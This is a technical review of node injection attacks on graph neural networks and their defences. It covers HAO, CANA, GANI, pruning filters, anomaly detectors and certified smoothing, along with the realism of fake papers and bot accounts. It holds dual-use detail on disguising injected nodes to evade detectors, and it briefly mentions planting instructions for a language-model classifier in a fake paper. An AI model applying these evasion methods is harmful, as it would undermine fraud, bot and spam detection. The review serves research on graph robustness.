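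Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that injection can do at least as much harm as modification on an undefended model. They also argued that optimising the injected features makes the new nodes unlike their neighbours, so a simple filter can remove them. They then changed the attack to get past the filter.

### From an added edge to an injected node

Chen and colleagues measure the threat of an attack by the lowest attack loss it can reach within its budget. Their Theorem 1 shows that an attacker who injects nodes can do at least as much harm as one who modifies the existing graph, with a budget no larger. This holds when both attackers face the same linearised GNN with fixed weights and make the best possible choices, their budgets are small compared with the graph, and every node has at least one neighbour.

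The proof turns each modification into an injected node. Suppose the modification attacker connects the target u to a node v of another class. The injection attacker can't add that edge, but can inject a node w and connect it to both u and v. In a one-layer linearised GCN, the added edge contributes X_v/√(d̃ᵤd̃ᵥ) to the target, where d̃ is again the degree after the attack plus one. The injected node has two edges, so it contributes X_w/√(3d̃ᵤ). The two contributions are equal if

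X_w = √(3/d̃ᵥ) X_v

If v started with four neighbours, the factor is √(3/6) = 0.71, so the injected node is a weaker copy of v. The factor never exceeds 1 because v had at least one neighbour, so the copy stays within the permitted range of features. The attacker can then optimise X_w further, which can only increase the harm. Several copies may also be similar enough for one injected node to replace them, which uses less of the attack budget.

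By definition, the mapping should give every original node the same prediction as the modification attack does, but the calculation matches the prediction only for the target. Under the modification attack, v also receives the features of u, which may push v into the wrong class, whereas under the injection attack v receives a weak copy of its own features, which supports its own class. One feature vector can't reproduce the modification attack's effects on both u and v unless the two nodes already have similar features.

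The comparison of budgets also favours injection, because an injected node counts as one unit, the same as one added edge, although it brings two edges and a full set of features. In the experiments on Cora, the attacker could inject 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, for a total of up to 1,200 edges, or 23% of the number already in the graph.

The proof also requires continuous features, so it does not directly apply to papers represented by discrete word features. With two layers, X_w needs negative values because it has to subtract part of the target's own features. Even so, the main claim agrees with the experiments, in which injection consistently did more damage than modification to an undefended model.

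### How optimisation makes injected nodes dissimilar

Chen and colleagues measure resemblance by cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The injected node starts as a copy of v, which belongs to a different class from the target. Each step of projected gradient descent moves the injected node's features in the direction that most harms the model's classification of the target. If features indicate class, this moves them away from the target's features, so the similarity between the two nodes never increases. A modification attacker cannot change features this way, because v is a real node whose features are already set.

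There are several ways to measure what this does to homophily:

- Label-based homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label. Fang and colleagues found averages between 0.87 and 0.91 on the largest connected parts of Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed.
- Edge-centric homophily is the cosine similarity between the features of two connected nodes.
- Node-centric homophily is the cosine similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features.

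An attacker doesn't know all the labels, so Chen and colleagues use features. They prefer the node-centric measure because it takes degrees into account, as a GCN does:

h_u = sim(r_u, X_u), where r_u = Σⱼ Xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ)

The sum runs over the neighbours j of node u, and d is the degree. Suppose a target has features (1, 0) and four neighbours, each with the same features and four edges. The target's homophily is 1. An injected node with a single edge and features (0, 1) lowers it to 0.89, while one with features (0, 10) lowers it to 0.20. The injected node's own homophily is 0 in both cases, because its features are orthogonal to those of its only neighbour.

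A graph's homophily by features can differ widely from its homophily by label. On Reddit, Chen and colleagues report 0.78 by label but only 0.31 by features. On their version of Citeseer, they report 0.74 by label and 0.90 by features. Feature similarity therefore gives a filter a stronger signal on some graphs than on others.

### Pruning dissimilar edges

This argument suggests removing edges between dissimilar nodes as a defence, which GNNGuard already did in 2020. At each layer, it compares the hidden values of connected nodes, drops edges where the similarity falls below a threshold and weights the remaining neighbours in proportion to their similarity.

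The original code compares every pair of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs. Chen and colleagues wrote a version, EGNNGuard, that compares only connected nodes and ran more than thirty times faster on Cora. They also built RGAT, which prunes by the similarity of the raw features, weights the surviving neighbours equally and adds layer normalisation. The table gives accuracy on Cora, with the last column averaged over all the attacks in their study:

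| Model | No attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.99% | 36.62% |
| GNNGuard | 83.58% | 64.96% |
| EGNNGuard | 84.45% | 64.27% |
| RGAT | 85.75% | 66.57% |

Pruning lowers accuracy only a little on the clean graph, and RGAT does slightly better than the GCN. The defender has to set a similarity threshold. The team chose theirs by running an attack and finding a value that worked on both clean and attacked data, usually 0.1.

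### What Theorem 2 assumes

The defender prunes every edge whose endpoints have similarity s or less, where s is the lowest similarity between any two connected nodes in the clean graph. By Theorem 2, an injection attack built by the mapping above, with features optimised by projected gradient descent, then does no more harm than the modification attack it came from.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about features. It assumes that every node of a given class has the same features, with a 1 in the position of its class and −1/(C−1) everywhere else, where C is the number of classes. A classifier could then determine a node's label from its features alone. On the real Cora dataset, a network that ignores the edges reaches only 61.75% accuracy.

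Under this assumption, two real nodes have a similarity of 1 if they share a class and −1/(C−1) if they don't. An edge that a modification attacker adds between nodes of different classes therefore has the lowest similarity possible between real nodes. This similarity can't exceed the defender's threshold s, so the defender deletes the edge along with the injected ones. The two attacks then do equal harm, which is consistent with the theorem that injection does no more harm than modification. The theorem doesn't show that modification still works where injection fails.

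The rule would also remove edges from the clean graph. About a fifth of Cora's edges join papers of different classes, and the defender would delete all of them. If a graph had no such edges, s would be 1 and the defender would delete every edge.

The proof is also informal about the case that matters most to an attacker, in which the injected node is similar enough to survive the pruning. Chen and colleagues call this unlikely because the optimisation would keep lowering the similarity. That is true if the attacker ignores the filter, but one who knows about it can stop optimising earlier.

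The experiments support the broader claim better than the theorem does. With GNNGuard in place, injection did little or no damage, while modification still changed some predictions. Real features vary within a class, so some edges between classes join nodes that are similar enough for GNNGuard to keep the edges.

Under the same assumption about features, a single injected node can flip a target's predicted class only if the similarity between the two falls below a threshold. This threshold is lower when the target has more neighbours, higher homophily, or a more confident prediction from a classifier that ignores the graph. A successful attack would therefore be easiest to notice on the nodes that are hardest to attack.

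### The harmonious adversarial objective

The attacker's answer is the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), which adds a similarity term to the attack loss:

minimise L_atk(G′) − λ × (average h_w over the injected nodes w)

L_atk is the usual loss, h_w is the injected node's homophily, and λ sets the weight given to homophily. A strict limit on similarity would not work with the usual optimisation, because almost every injected edge would violate it and be removed. With a soft penalty, the optimisation can search for features that are both harmful and ordinary. The team tried values of λ from 0.5 to 8 and chose one that didn't weaken the attack on the surrogate model.

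An injected node can be both harmful and similar to its target only if similarity does not fully determine class. Suppose the model uses only the first two of four features. The target has features (1, 0, 3, 3), and the attacker wants a neighbour with a high second value. A node with features (0, 5, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0 to the target, so GNNGuard would remove it. If the attacker copies the target's last two features to make the node (0, 5, 3, 3), the similarity rises to 0.63 and the effect on the prediction stays the same, because the model ignores those features.

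Under the assumption of Theorem 2, there are no spare features. With two classes, a node has features (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the model weighs the two features equally, any injected node with a positive similarity to the target supports the target's own class, so a filter that deletes every edge with a similarity of zero or less would block every harmful node. Theorem 3 keeps this assumption and states that injection with HAO does at least as much harm to a pruning defence as injection without it, which would hold even if the harm were equal. HAO succeeds in practice because of the real features that the theorem leaves out.

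Chen and colleagues also adapted the choice of edges. Earlier attacks pick edges on the assumption that the features will later do as much damage as possible, which is no longer true under HAO. They propose four variants:

- MetaGIA chooses edges by gradients that account for the later optimisation of the features, much as Metattack accounts for retraining.
- AGIA gives each possible edge a weight between 0 and 1, optimises the weights and the features in turn, and keeps the edges with the largest weights.
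- ATDGIA changes TDGIA's edge score so that it skips targets the surrogate already misclassifies and prefers those it is unsure about.
- SeqGIA attacks the most vulnerable targets first, in batches, so that the gradient methods can run on large graphs.

In the experiments, the similarity term affected only the features. Using it to choose edges as well made the attacks less effective, so the team set its weight for edges to zero.

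### Evidence from 38 defences

The team tested the attacks on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, Reddit, ogbn-arxiv, the KDD Cup graph and Computers, a graph of products bought together on Amazon. They built every attack on a three-layer GCN and then ran it against models they had trained on the clean graph.

Of the 38 defences, 24 are versions of GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT that cover every combination of layer normalisation at the input, layer normalisation between layers, and adversarial training. GNNGuard and its faster version account for eight more, RGAT for four, and RobustGCN, a model designed to resist attacks, for two.

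The table gives the highest accuracy in a group of defences, first for the similarity-based ones and then for the most robust group, which combines several protections:

| | Cora | Citeseer | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based, no attack | 85.74% | 74.85% | 93.17% |
| Similarity-based, TDGIA | 83.44% | 74.76% | 88.32% |
| Similarity-based, TDGIA with HAO | 56.95% | 60.91% | 74.77% |
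| Most robust group, TDGIA with HAO | 79.45% | 72.51% | 90.42% |
| A network that ignores the graph | 61.75% | 65.55% | 84.14% |

TDGIA without HAO barely affects the best similarity-based defence on Cora and Citeseer. When HAO is added, that defence is less accurate on all three graphs than a network that ignores the edges. ATDGIA with HAO is even stronger on Cora, where it reduces the best similarity-based defence to 42.18% accuracy.

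The table leaves out ogbn-arxiv because the published summary and the detailed results attach the same figures to different attacks.

Because these are maxima, the figures in one column can belong to different models. On Cora, GNNGuard supplies the 83.44%, while the 85.74% and the 56.95% come from RGAT. Following individual models shows more clearly what HAO does:

| Defence on Cora | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO |
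|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 83.61% | 83.44% | 50.79% |
| RGAT | 85.74% | 81.79% | 56.95% |
| EGNNGuard, normalised, adversarially trained | 83.48% | 83.13% | 77.93% |
| GCN, normalised, not adversarially trained | 84.47% | 70.69% | 72.90% |
| GCN, normalised, adversarially trained | 86.37% | 79.31% | 79.45% |

GNNGuard loses almost no accuracy to TDGIA but 33 points to TDGIA with HAO. The GCN without adversarial training keeps two points more accuracy when the attacker uses HAO, because disguising the injected nodes weakens the attack. Under TDGIA with HAO, the best of all 38 defences on Cora is the GCN with normalisation and adversarial training, which doesn't prune anything. HAO therefore defeats defences that prune by similarity but makes little difference to those that rely on general robustness.

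Averaged over all 38 defences, adding HAO to TDGIA lowers accuracy only from 66.86% to 65.22% on Cora and from 66.79% to 65.46% on Computers, but from 52.45% to 46.61% on Citeseer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HAO makes the attack weaker against undefended models and stronger against pruning, and that this trade-off grows with λ. With a large enough λ, the attack lowers the accuracy of both kinds of model below that of the network that ignores the graph.

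The attack budgets were large. In a separate test on 800 chosen targets in Computers, the attacker could add 100 nodes with up to 150 edges each, or up to about 19 edges per target. The best similarity-based defence had an accuracy of 87.21% under plain TDGIA and 71.39% under TDGIA with HAO. It is unclear how much of this drop would remain with one or two edges per target.

### CANA: imitating the whole distribution

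Tao and colleagues objected in 2022 that a node can resemble its neighbours and still look abnormal in other ways. They tested injected nodes with five standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual data points without using any information about attacks. On ogbn-products, the detectors caught 98% of the nodes that G-NIA injected. When G-NIA was combined with HAO, they still caught 91%.

HAO measures cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, so a node's features can point in the same direction as its neighbours' and still have values many times larger. This would explain why nodes injected with HAO were still far from real nodes on ogbn-products. The average distance from an injected node's features to those of the nearest real node was 23.4 for G-NIA and 9.6 with HAO, compared with 0.7 between real nodes. For TDGIA, HAO increased the distance from 3.5 to 10.9.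 The paper reporting these distances attributes them to HAO's narrow focus on smoothness, meaning similarity between neighbours.

In the CANA method, injected nodes are well camouflaged if their ego networks follow the same distribution as those of real nodes. A node's ego network consists of the node, the nodes within two edges of it, and all their features and connections.

CANA trains a discriminator to distinguish the ego networks of injected nodes from those of original nodes. Unlike the discriminator in the 2018 Greedy-GAN attack, it uses edges as well as features. The attacker minimises the sum of the attack loss, a term for fooling the discriminator, and a term that rewards differences among the injected nodes. Without the last term, the attacker might find one way to fool the discriminator and use it for every node.

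The Graph Fréchet Distance measures camouflage by turning each ego network into a vector and comparing the means and covariances of the vectors for real and injected nodes. It is adapted from a measure of how realistic generated images look.

They tested the attacks against the five detectors, an adversarially trained model and GNNGuard. The table shows the median share of targets misclassified across these seven:

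| Graph | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with HAO | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | 25.20% | 24.34% | 25.54% | 56.07% |
| Reddit | 9.25% | 8.15% | 8.60% | 45.83% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 30.28% | 28.50% | 34.00% | 34.74% |

G-NIA does no damage when its injected nodes are filtered, although it made a GCN misclassify 99.90% of the targets on Reddit without filtering. CANA restores much of the attack's strength on two graphs but only a little on ogbn-arxiv, where node features have a narrow range.

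After filtering, the error rate on Reddit is lower under G-NIA than with no attack. The rate under G-NIA, 8.15%, equals the unfiltered GCN's error rate on the clean graph in the original G-NIA experiments. Apparently the detectors removed the injected nodes and little else under attack, but removed real nodes from the clean graph. This would happen if they always delete a fixed share of the graph, set to match the size of the attack, which a real defender wouldn't know.

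The attack was also very large, injecting one node for each target when the targets made up 20% of the graph. On ogbn-products, this added 2,099 nodes to the 10,494 real ones. Although each injected node may look ordinary, the graph's sudden growth by a fifth would look unusual.

CANA doesn't beat HAO against every defence. Against GNNGuard on Reddit, TDGIA with HAO caused 50.47% misclassification, while TDGIA with CANA caused 25.84%. HAO was designed to evade similarity pruning and CANA to evade anomaly detectors, and here each did better against the defence it was designed for.

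Camouflage also weakens an attack when the defender isn't trying to detect injected nodes. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker first inject 1% of the planned nodes without camouflage. If the attack works, there is probably no filter, and the attacker can inject the rest without camouflage too. If it fails, the attacker can switch to CANA. This assumes that the attacker can see whether the predictions have changed, and that the failed nodes don't alert the defender.

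### GANI: ordinary nodes in the wrong places

GANI, an untargeted poisoning attack by Fang and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach to HAO. It gives each injected node typical features and a typical number of edges, then connects it to nodes of other classes.

For each new node, GANI copies the degree of a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average degree. It then picks a class at random and gives the node that class's most common features, as many as an average node has. On graphs with continuous features, each value is the average of that feature's non-zero values within the class.

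GANI chooses the injected nodes' edges with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 40 candidate sets of neighbours, mixes and mutates them for 100 rounds, and keeps the sets that cause the most errors in a linearised GCN. Many sets cause the same number of errors, so GANI breaks ties by choosing the one that lowers label-based homophily most, whereas HAO tries to preserve homophily.

With 5% added nodes, GANI lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.60% to 77.25% on Cora and from 86.49% to 83.92% on Pubmed. The best of the adapted older attacks lowered it to 81.00% and 84.98%. The comparison put TDGIA at a disadvantage because it used features copied from real nodes instead of its own optimised ones. On Cora, GANI caused about one extra error per injected node.

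Most of GANI's effect on accuracy comes from its edges. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 83.00% with GANI's features and random edges, close to its accuracy with no attack, but fell to 79.46% with random features and GANI's edges.

Removing edges between nodes with few features in common gave little protection against the GANI attack. On Cora, this defence kept accuracy at 78.35%, one percentage point above the plain GCN. GANI's injected nodes contain the most common words of a class, so they may share enough words with many other papers for the defence to leave their edges in place.

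Fang and colleagues also ran DOMINANT, a detector that learns to reconstruct a graph's edges and features and flags the nodes it reconstructs worst. It flagged none of the injected nodes on any of the four graphs. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random injected node as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.32 on Cora and 0.20 on Pubmed. Guessing would give 0.5.

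On Pubmed, the AUC is far below 0.5 because the detector rates the injected nodes as more normal than most real nodes. A defender who reversed the ranking and searched for suspiciously typical nodes would get an AUC of 0.80. Looking for duplicate features would be easier still, because GANI gives identical features to all injected nodes of the same class. Injecting 5% of Pubmed's node count adds about 986 nodes, or roughly 330 exact copies for each of the three classes. Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could hide the copies by adding some randomness, but they don't test how much this would weaken the attack.

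### Later objections to HAO

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) repeated the comparison with and without HAO on six graphs. The table shows results for AGIA with 5% added nodes. A score of 1 again means no damage, and lower scores mean stronger attacks. The undefended models are a GCN, a GAT and APPNP, and the defended ones are GNNGuard, its faster version and RGAT.

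| Graph | Features | Undefended | Undefended, with HAO | Defended | Defended, with HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Discrete | 0.920 | 0.923 | 0.981 | 0.910 |
| Citeseer | Discrete | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Cora, benchmark version | Continuous | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.987 | 0.828 |
| Citeseer, benchmark version | Continuous | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.992 | 0.856 |
| Pubmed | Continuous | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
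| ogbn-arxiv | Continuous | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.856 |

HAO weakens the attack on undefended models on every graph. The effect is small for AGIA but larger for TDGIA, where the change from 0.947 to 0.985 on Citeseer removes most of the damage.

The researchers also conclude that HAO is less effective on discrete features. They base this on plots of node similarity for one graph of each type, but the scores are mostly consistent with it. Against defended models, HAO improves AGIA by 0.05 to 0.07 on the two graphs with discrete features and by 0.13 to 0.16 on three of the four with continuous features. The gain on the fourth, Pubmed, is 0.06.

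They suspect the cause is HAO's reliance on the surrogate's gradients, since gradients suit continuous values better. The feature budget may matter too. If an injected paper can have only 20 words, every word it shares with its neighbours for disguise takes the place of a harmful one. A continuous feature vector avoids this trade-off as long as each value has its own limit.

The paper's own attack, QUGIA (misprinted as QUAGIA in its results tables), disguises each new node by starting with a copy of the target's features. It connects the node to the target and some of the target's neighbours, then changes a fixed number of features to the opposite end of their range. It queries the victim model after each attempt, keeps the changes that help, and learns which features are worth trying. With 5% added nodes, its scores lie between 0.74 and 0.84 on all six graphs, with or without a defence.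 Because only a few features differ from a real node's, a search for near-duplicates might find these nodes even though similarity pruning doesn't.

It is less clear whether HAO needs a homophilous graph. Tao and colleagues say that it does. Chen and colleagues had tested it on Chameleon, where only about a quarter of the edges join nodes with the same label, and ATDGIA with HAO lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence from 61.95% to 36.93%. But Chameleon's homophily by features is 0.62, slightly higher than Cora's 0.59, so the test doesn't show what happens when neighbours have dissimilar features. HAO also weakened the attack with randomly placed edges, raising average accuracy across all the defences from 33.24% to 38.00%.

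The argument about dissimilar edges may apply even less to other models and tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studied models in which every node can draw on every other node, whether or not an edge connects them, so deleting an injected node's edges doesn't necessarily cut it off. Its injection experiments also involved classifying whole graphs, where the attacker doesn't need to mislead any particular neighbour. Attackers who knew a model fully could halve its accuracy by changing 2% of the edges through injected nodes, but training on such attacks made the models much more robust.

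### Defences with a guarantee

Attackers can design attacks to evade each of these filters. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, however well the injected nodes are disguised.

Many certificates rely on randomised smoothing. The defender makes many random versions of the graph, for example by deleting most of the edges, classifies the target node in each version and takes a majority vote. An injected node can affect only the versions in which its edges remain.

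Suppose each random version of the graph keeps each edge with a probability of 10%, the model averages over direct neighbours only, and the winning class gets 95% of the votes on the clean graph. If an attacker attaches five nodes to the target, at least one of the new edges appears in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the versions. Even if the attacker changes the vote in all of those, the original class keeps at least 54% of the votes. With six nodes, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority, so the proof fails. The drawback is that the model has to classify nodes well with only a tenth of their edges.

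*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) develops a smoothing defence specifically for graph injection attacks. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, point out that existing certificates are very weak because they check each node separately. Each certificate has to assume that the attacker spends the entire budget on that node, although a real attacker has one budget for all the targets.

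Suppose an attacker can inject six edges in total, and it takes three to flip each of ten targets. The attacker could flip any one target, so a certificate that checks each target separately covers none of them. But six edges can flip at most two targets, so checking all ten together guarantees that at least eight predictions hold.

Lai and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem that finds the largest number of targets one attacker could flip. The exact problem is hard to solve because it involves yes-or-no choices, so they relax it to a linear program that allows fractional ones. The relaxation can only overestimate the attacker, so the guarantee stays valid, though it may cover fewer nodes than are actually robust. On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the share of certified nodes rose from 0.0% to 81.2%, and the linear program took less than a minute.

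With a collective certificate, the defender knows that at least 81.2% of the predictions will stay the same, but not which ones. Some of those predictions may have been wrong before the attack, because the certificate guarantees only that they don't change. The result depends on a limit on how many edges each injected node may have, since an attacker with unlimited edges could attach every injected node to every target.

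## How realistic node injection is

Papers on node injection usually start from the argument Wang, Cheng and colleagues made in 2018, that registering new accounts is easier than breaking into existing ones. Sun and colleagues add that an attacker could change a Facebook user's friendships by breaking into the site's database or persuading the user, but that doing so without being caught would be hard. Wang, Luo and colleagues apply the 2018 argument to Twitter and Weibo. Ju and colleagues call editing existing nodes impractical, as do Fang and colleagues.

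As a comparison with modification attacks, the argument is reasonable. Whether anyone could carry out the injection attacks themselves is a separate question, and the answer depends on six assumptions:

- The attacker cannot edit existing records.
- The attacker can create new ones cheaply.
- The attacker can link them to whichever nodes the algorithm picks.
- The attacker can give them any features within the budget.
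- The attacker can see the graph.
- The system will run its model on a graph that contains the new nodes.

### Old records and new ones

Attackers with a clear motive often already own the target node. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, attack detectors of automated Twitter accounts by placing a new bot next to an existing one that the attacker also runs, so that the detector classifies both as human. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulate gangs that want their own fraudulent nodes to pass as honest.

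These attackers can edit the target as well as inject nodes around it, so a test that allows only injection understates what they can do. *S-GAP* (2026) covers both kinds of attack on language models that classify graph nodes. In one setting the attacker injects nodes, and in the other the attacker rewrites the target's text and changes its links.

New records are easy to add in some places. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers invented an author and put six fake documents on a university website. Each cited 129 papers by the researchers' own group. Google Scholar, a search engine that counts citations, indexed the documents, and the citation count of one of the researchers, Emilio Delgado López-Cózar, rose from 862 to 1,297. Each fake document had more references than the 100 edges the KDD Cup allowed an injected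 node.

Language models have since made it easier to write fake papers too. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers created a profile for a fictional author at a fictional university, with papers written by ChatGPT. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations, all from the author's own papers, and never asked for verification. Faking an insurance claim presumably takes more effort than faking a preprint.

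### Links that need someone's consent

Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who creates fake profiles and then manipulates real members into linking to them. This reduces the advantage they claim over modification attacks, because they list persuading members to change their links as one of the difficulties of those attacks. Their method, NIPA, can link a fake node to any node in the graph, as if every member would accept.

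An attacker who links to one of the target's neighbours instead, as in the indirect version of AFGSM, still needs that neighbour to accept the request. Refusals also make the attack easier to notice. If users accept three in ten requests, an attacker who needs three links to one target has to send about ten, and the target sees all of them.

On other graphs, the attacker can create the link without anyone's permission. On Reddit, one account can connect a new post to almost any post open to comments by commenting on both. An attacker could link two products by buying them together, though probably not with a single purchase. Retweeting a public post also requires no permission. Foth and colleagues attack fake-news detectors that classify trees of retweets, and they require every altered graph to remain a valid tree.

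### The direction of a citation

A fake paper can cite any real one, but real papers have no reason to cite it. The standard GCN passes information both ways along each citation, so when a fake paper cites a real one, the fake paper's features enter the prediction for the real paper, even though the real paper hasn't changed.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, argue that a node's outgoing links deserve more trust than its incoming ones, since faking the outgoing links means taking over the node. They tested a GCN that averages only over outgoing links on the citation graph Cora-ML. The attacker could add or remove links between existing papers but could not touch the targets' own references. These are the accuracies at the largest budget:

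| Model | No attack | Attack built on a standard GCN | Attack built on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Standard GCN | 89.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| GCN with outgoing links only | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.5% |

The collapse in the last column comes from changes to the references of papers other than the targets. At half this budget, the attacker made 66% of its changes to the references of papers that the targets cite.

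A node injection attacker cannot make an existing paper cite a fake one, so the fake papers' features never reach an existing paper through outgoing links, however many layers the model has. The averages don't change either, because each paper divides by its number of outgoing links. A trained model that uses only outgoing links would therefore give every existing paper exactly the same prediction after the attack. In this experiment, using only outgoing links lowered accuracy on the clean graph by three points, which is less than the spread between runs.

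Wang, Luo and colleagues write that their algorithms extend easily to directed graphs, but that holds only if the model still uses incoming links. Hou and colleagues recommend using both directions with a higher weight for outgoing links, which still gives fake papers some influence. If outgoing links count 0.8 and incoming ones 0.2, and the target cites four papers, one fake paper that cites the target supplies 0.2/3.4 = 6% of the target's average, and a hundred supply 86%. If both directions counted equally, one fake paper would supply 20%.

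Directed edges do not prevent node injection attacks if the target cooperates with the attacker. A bot can follow an injected account back, and members of a fraud gang can link to each other.

### From a feature vector to a text

AFGSM, G-NIA and TDGIA produce feature vectors for the nodes they inject. In practice, an attacker has to post an abstract, a profile or a product description, which the defender converts into features by a method the attacker may not know. Wang, Luo and colleagues recognised this problem when they tested attacks that change only edges. Limiting the size of each feature doesn't solve it, because a vector can stay within the limit without matching any text a person could write.

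Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains when the injected content is text. They attacked trained three-layer GCNs on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 papers with 20 edges each, or about 1.5 edges per test node. The node features came from GTR, a language model that represents a text as a unit-length vector.

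They first optimised the vectors and used a second model to turn them back into text. The resulting text was a poor match, and on Cora the cosine similarity between its vector and the intended one was only 0.14. Adding HAO, which keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours, raised the similarity to 0.67, because vectors close to those of real papers are easier to express in words.

They also asked GPT-3.5 to write harmful papers directly, for example papers unlike those they would connect to. The table gives the GCN's accuracy. The last three rows use MetaGIA's method of choosing edges:

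| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Best attack that injects vectors | 31.1% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
| Vectors turned into text | 71.4% | 69.4% | 59.0% |
| Vectors turned into text, with HAO | 65.8% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Text written by GPT-3.5 to differ from its neighbours | 80.8% | 73.3% | 77.5% |

Turning the injected nodes' vectors into text preserved only 38% of the damage on Cora, 20% on Citeseer and 59% on Pubmed, even with the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), and the text was incoherent. GPT-3.5 wrote readable papers, but they did only 5% to 21% of the damage.

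### Writing to a list of words

Lei and colleagues' third method, WTGIA, works when the defender represents each paper by which of 500 common words it contains. The attack chooses the words, and a language model writes an abstract that includes them and, where possible, avoids the rest of the vocabulary. With randomly chosen edges on Cora, these abstracts lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.5% to 48.3%. How much an attack weakens when its features are turned into text therefore depends on the type of feature, because it is much easier to write text that matches a list of words than text that matches a dense vector.

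A similarity filter still leaves this attacker many choices of words. If the target contains k words from the vocabulary, the fake paper may contain m, and the filter removes edges with a cosine similarity below c, then the fake paper can include up to m − c√(mk) words that the target lacks. With 30 words in each paper and a threshold of 0.1, only three words have to match, and the other 27 can be words the target lacks.

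Readability is a tighter limit. An average Cora paper contains about 30 of the 500 words, and the fullest contains about 85. On Cora and Citeseer, the attacker needed about as many words as the fullest real paper, or more, to take ten points off the accuracy of a model that prunes dissimilar neighbours. The language models also left out more of the required words as the lists grew, and the attack worked best on these two graphs at around 50 words. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 3 model, so current models would probably fit more words into a sensible abstract.

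AFGSM allows two words to appear together only if a real paper contains both. This rule does little to keep a text sensible, because with the 500-word vocabularies, real papers contain 97% of all possible word pairs on Cora and 99.97% on Pubmed. The rule probably excluded more pairs in AFGSM's own tests, which used up to 3,703 words.

### The defender chooses how to read the text

Even if the injected text were better written, the attacker would still not know how the defender processes it. The WTGIA abstracts lowered accuracy to 48.3% when the defender used word lists, but accuracy was 78.2% when the defender used GTR. Text made from GTR vectors lowered accuracy to 66.7% under GTR but only to 84.9% under word lists, which drop unusual words.

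A defender can also give the text to a language model and skip the GNN. Lei and colleagues tested this with the strongest WTGIA variant for each graph. The language model saw the target's text, with or without the text of some of its neighbours, and no labelled examples:

| Graph | GCN, no attack | Language model with neighbours, no attack | The same, under attack | Language model without neighbours |
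|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 67.9% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 69.2% | 67.7% | 59.5% |
| Pubmed | 87.9% | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.8% |

On Pubmed, this defence does not reduce accuracy, because the language model does as well without the neighbours. On Cora, it lowers accuracy by almost nine points even without an attack. WTGIA was also aimed at a GCN. An attacker who expected a language model could put instructions for it in the fake paper, but the experiment did not test this.

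On social media, an attacker cannot freely set every attribute of an injected account. Wang, Nie and colleagues convert the vector of an injected bot back into account attributes, which they keep within the range of human users. On two Twitter datasets, more than 73% of the attacks succeeded and the detectors caught fewer than 13% of the new bots. An attacker can write the description and the tweets at will, but the attributes also include the number of followers, the number of active days and whether Twitter has verified the account. A new account has none of these, so the attacker would have to wait or buy an old account.

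### Graphs whose features come from language models

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, AAAI 2026) attacks GNNs that take their features from a language model. The attack picks a class and samples the injected node's features from existing nodes of that class, so each feature vector comes from a real text and the attacker doesn't have to write any.

The attack then searches for harmful combinations of class and links by scoring a pool of candidates, then recombining and mutating the best. Each score is the change in the model's confidence within two edges of the new node, plus the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is. The table gives the accuracy of a model called One for All, retrained after the attacker added 5% more nodes. The simple baseline uses a rule of thumb that favours well-connected nodes.

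| Graph | No attack | Simple baseline | Best other attack | GRAPHTEXTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 72.4% | 62.6% (Nettack) | 62.0% |
| Pubmed | 76.2% | 51.0% | 43.1% (WTGIA) | 42.1% |
| Wiki-CS | 76.3% | 70.0% | 61.0% (WTGIA) | 61.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 69.3% | 66.7% (G²A2C) | 66.6% |
| ogbn-products | 83.5% | 75.3% | 69.5% (GANI) | 69.1% |

The results give two clean accuracies for Pubmed, 71.7% and 76.2%. The higher one is more plausible, because accuracy was still 71.8% after attacks that rewrote the text of existing nodes.

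GNNs with language-model features are clearly vulnerable to injection, but the evidence that this attack is better than the older ones is weak. Its lead is about a point or less, which is roughly how much results vary between runs, and WTGIA beats it on Wiki-CS. Removing PageRank from the score changed the result on Wiki-CS by only 0.6 points.

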